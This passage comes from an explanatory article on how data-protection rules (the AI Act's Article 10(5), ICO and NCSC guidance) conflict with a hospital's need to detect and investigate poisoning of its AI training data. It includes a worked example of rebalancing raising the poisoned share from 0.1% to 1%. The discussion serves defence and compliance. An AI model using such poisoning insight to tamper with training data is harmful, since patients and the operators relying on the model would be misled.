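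The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, supports this compromise. Article 10(5) allows developers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access and delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. (The European Commission's original Omnibus proposal moved this permission to a new article and widened it, so developers should check the amended text.)

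This permission resolves only part of the conflict, because it is for correcting bias and doesn't clearly allow a hospital to keep ethnicity data just to look for poisoned data. A bias test could still happen to reveal an attack on one group. If the hospital deletes the ethnicity data after correcting a bias, it may need to collect the data again when it retrains the model.

The ICO also accepts that organisations may need to balance minimisation against making a model more accurate and less discriminatory, but gives no formula for doing so. Computer Weekly's *ICO launches guidance on AI and data protection* quotes the ICO's suggestion that developers could correct an imbalanced dataset by adding or removing data about particular groups.

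Whether the hospital balances its data by adding or removing records affects the share that is poisoned. Suppose it has 95,000 records from the majority group and 5,000 from a minority, and 100 of the minority records are poisoned. Cutting the majority records to 5,000 would balance the groups and look like good minimisation, but it would raise the overall poison rate from 0.1% to 1%. Collecting more minority records from a trusted source would avoid this, but the hospital would hold more sensitive data.

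### How long should the hospital keep its training data?

The AI Act creates a similar conflict by requiring developers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years after they put the system on the market. The documentation covers where the training data came from and how the developers selected, labelled and cleaned it. It doesn't have to contain the dataset itself, so the hospital can meet this duty and still delete patients' records.

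That may not be enough to investigate an attack. The NCSC recommends version control so that a developer can return a dataset to a known good state, which is possible only if the old version still exists. It also expects developers to know when they must delete data, but doesn't explain how to reconcile deletion with keeping old versions.

In its toolkit, the ICO tells organisations to delete training data they no longer need, but also to consider whether they will have to reproduce their results later. They can keep data beyond the normal limit if they document the reason and someone approves it. If a system can't permanently delete the data, they can restrict access to it or anonymise it.

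A hospital that wants to keep a sealed copy of its training data could therefore record a specific purpose, such as investigating suspected tampering, and explain why hashes and provenance records alone wouldn't be enough. Keeping everything indefinitely in case it proves useful would be much harder to justify.
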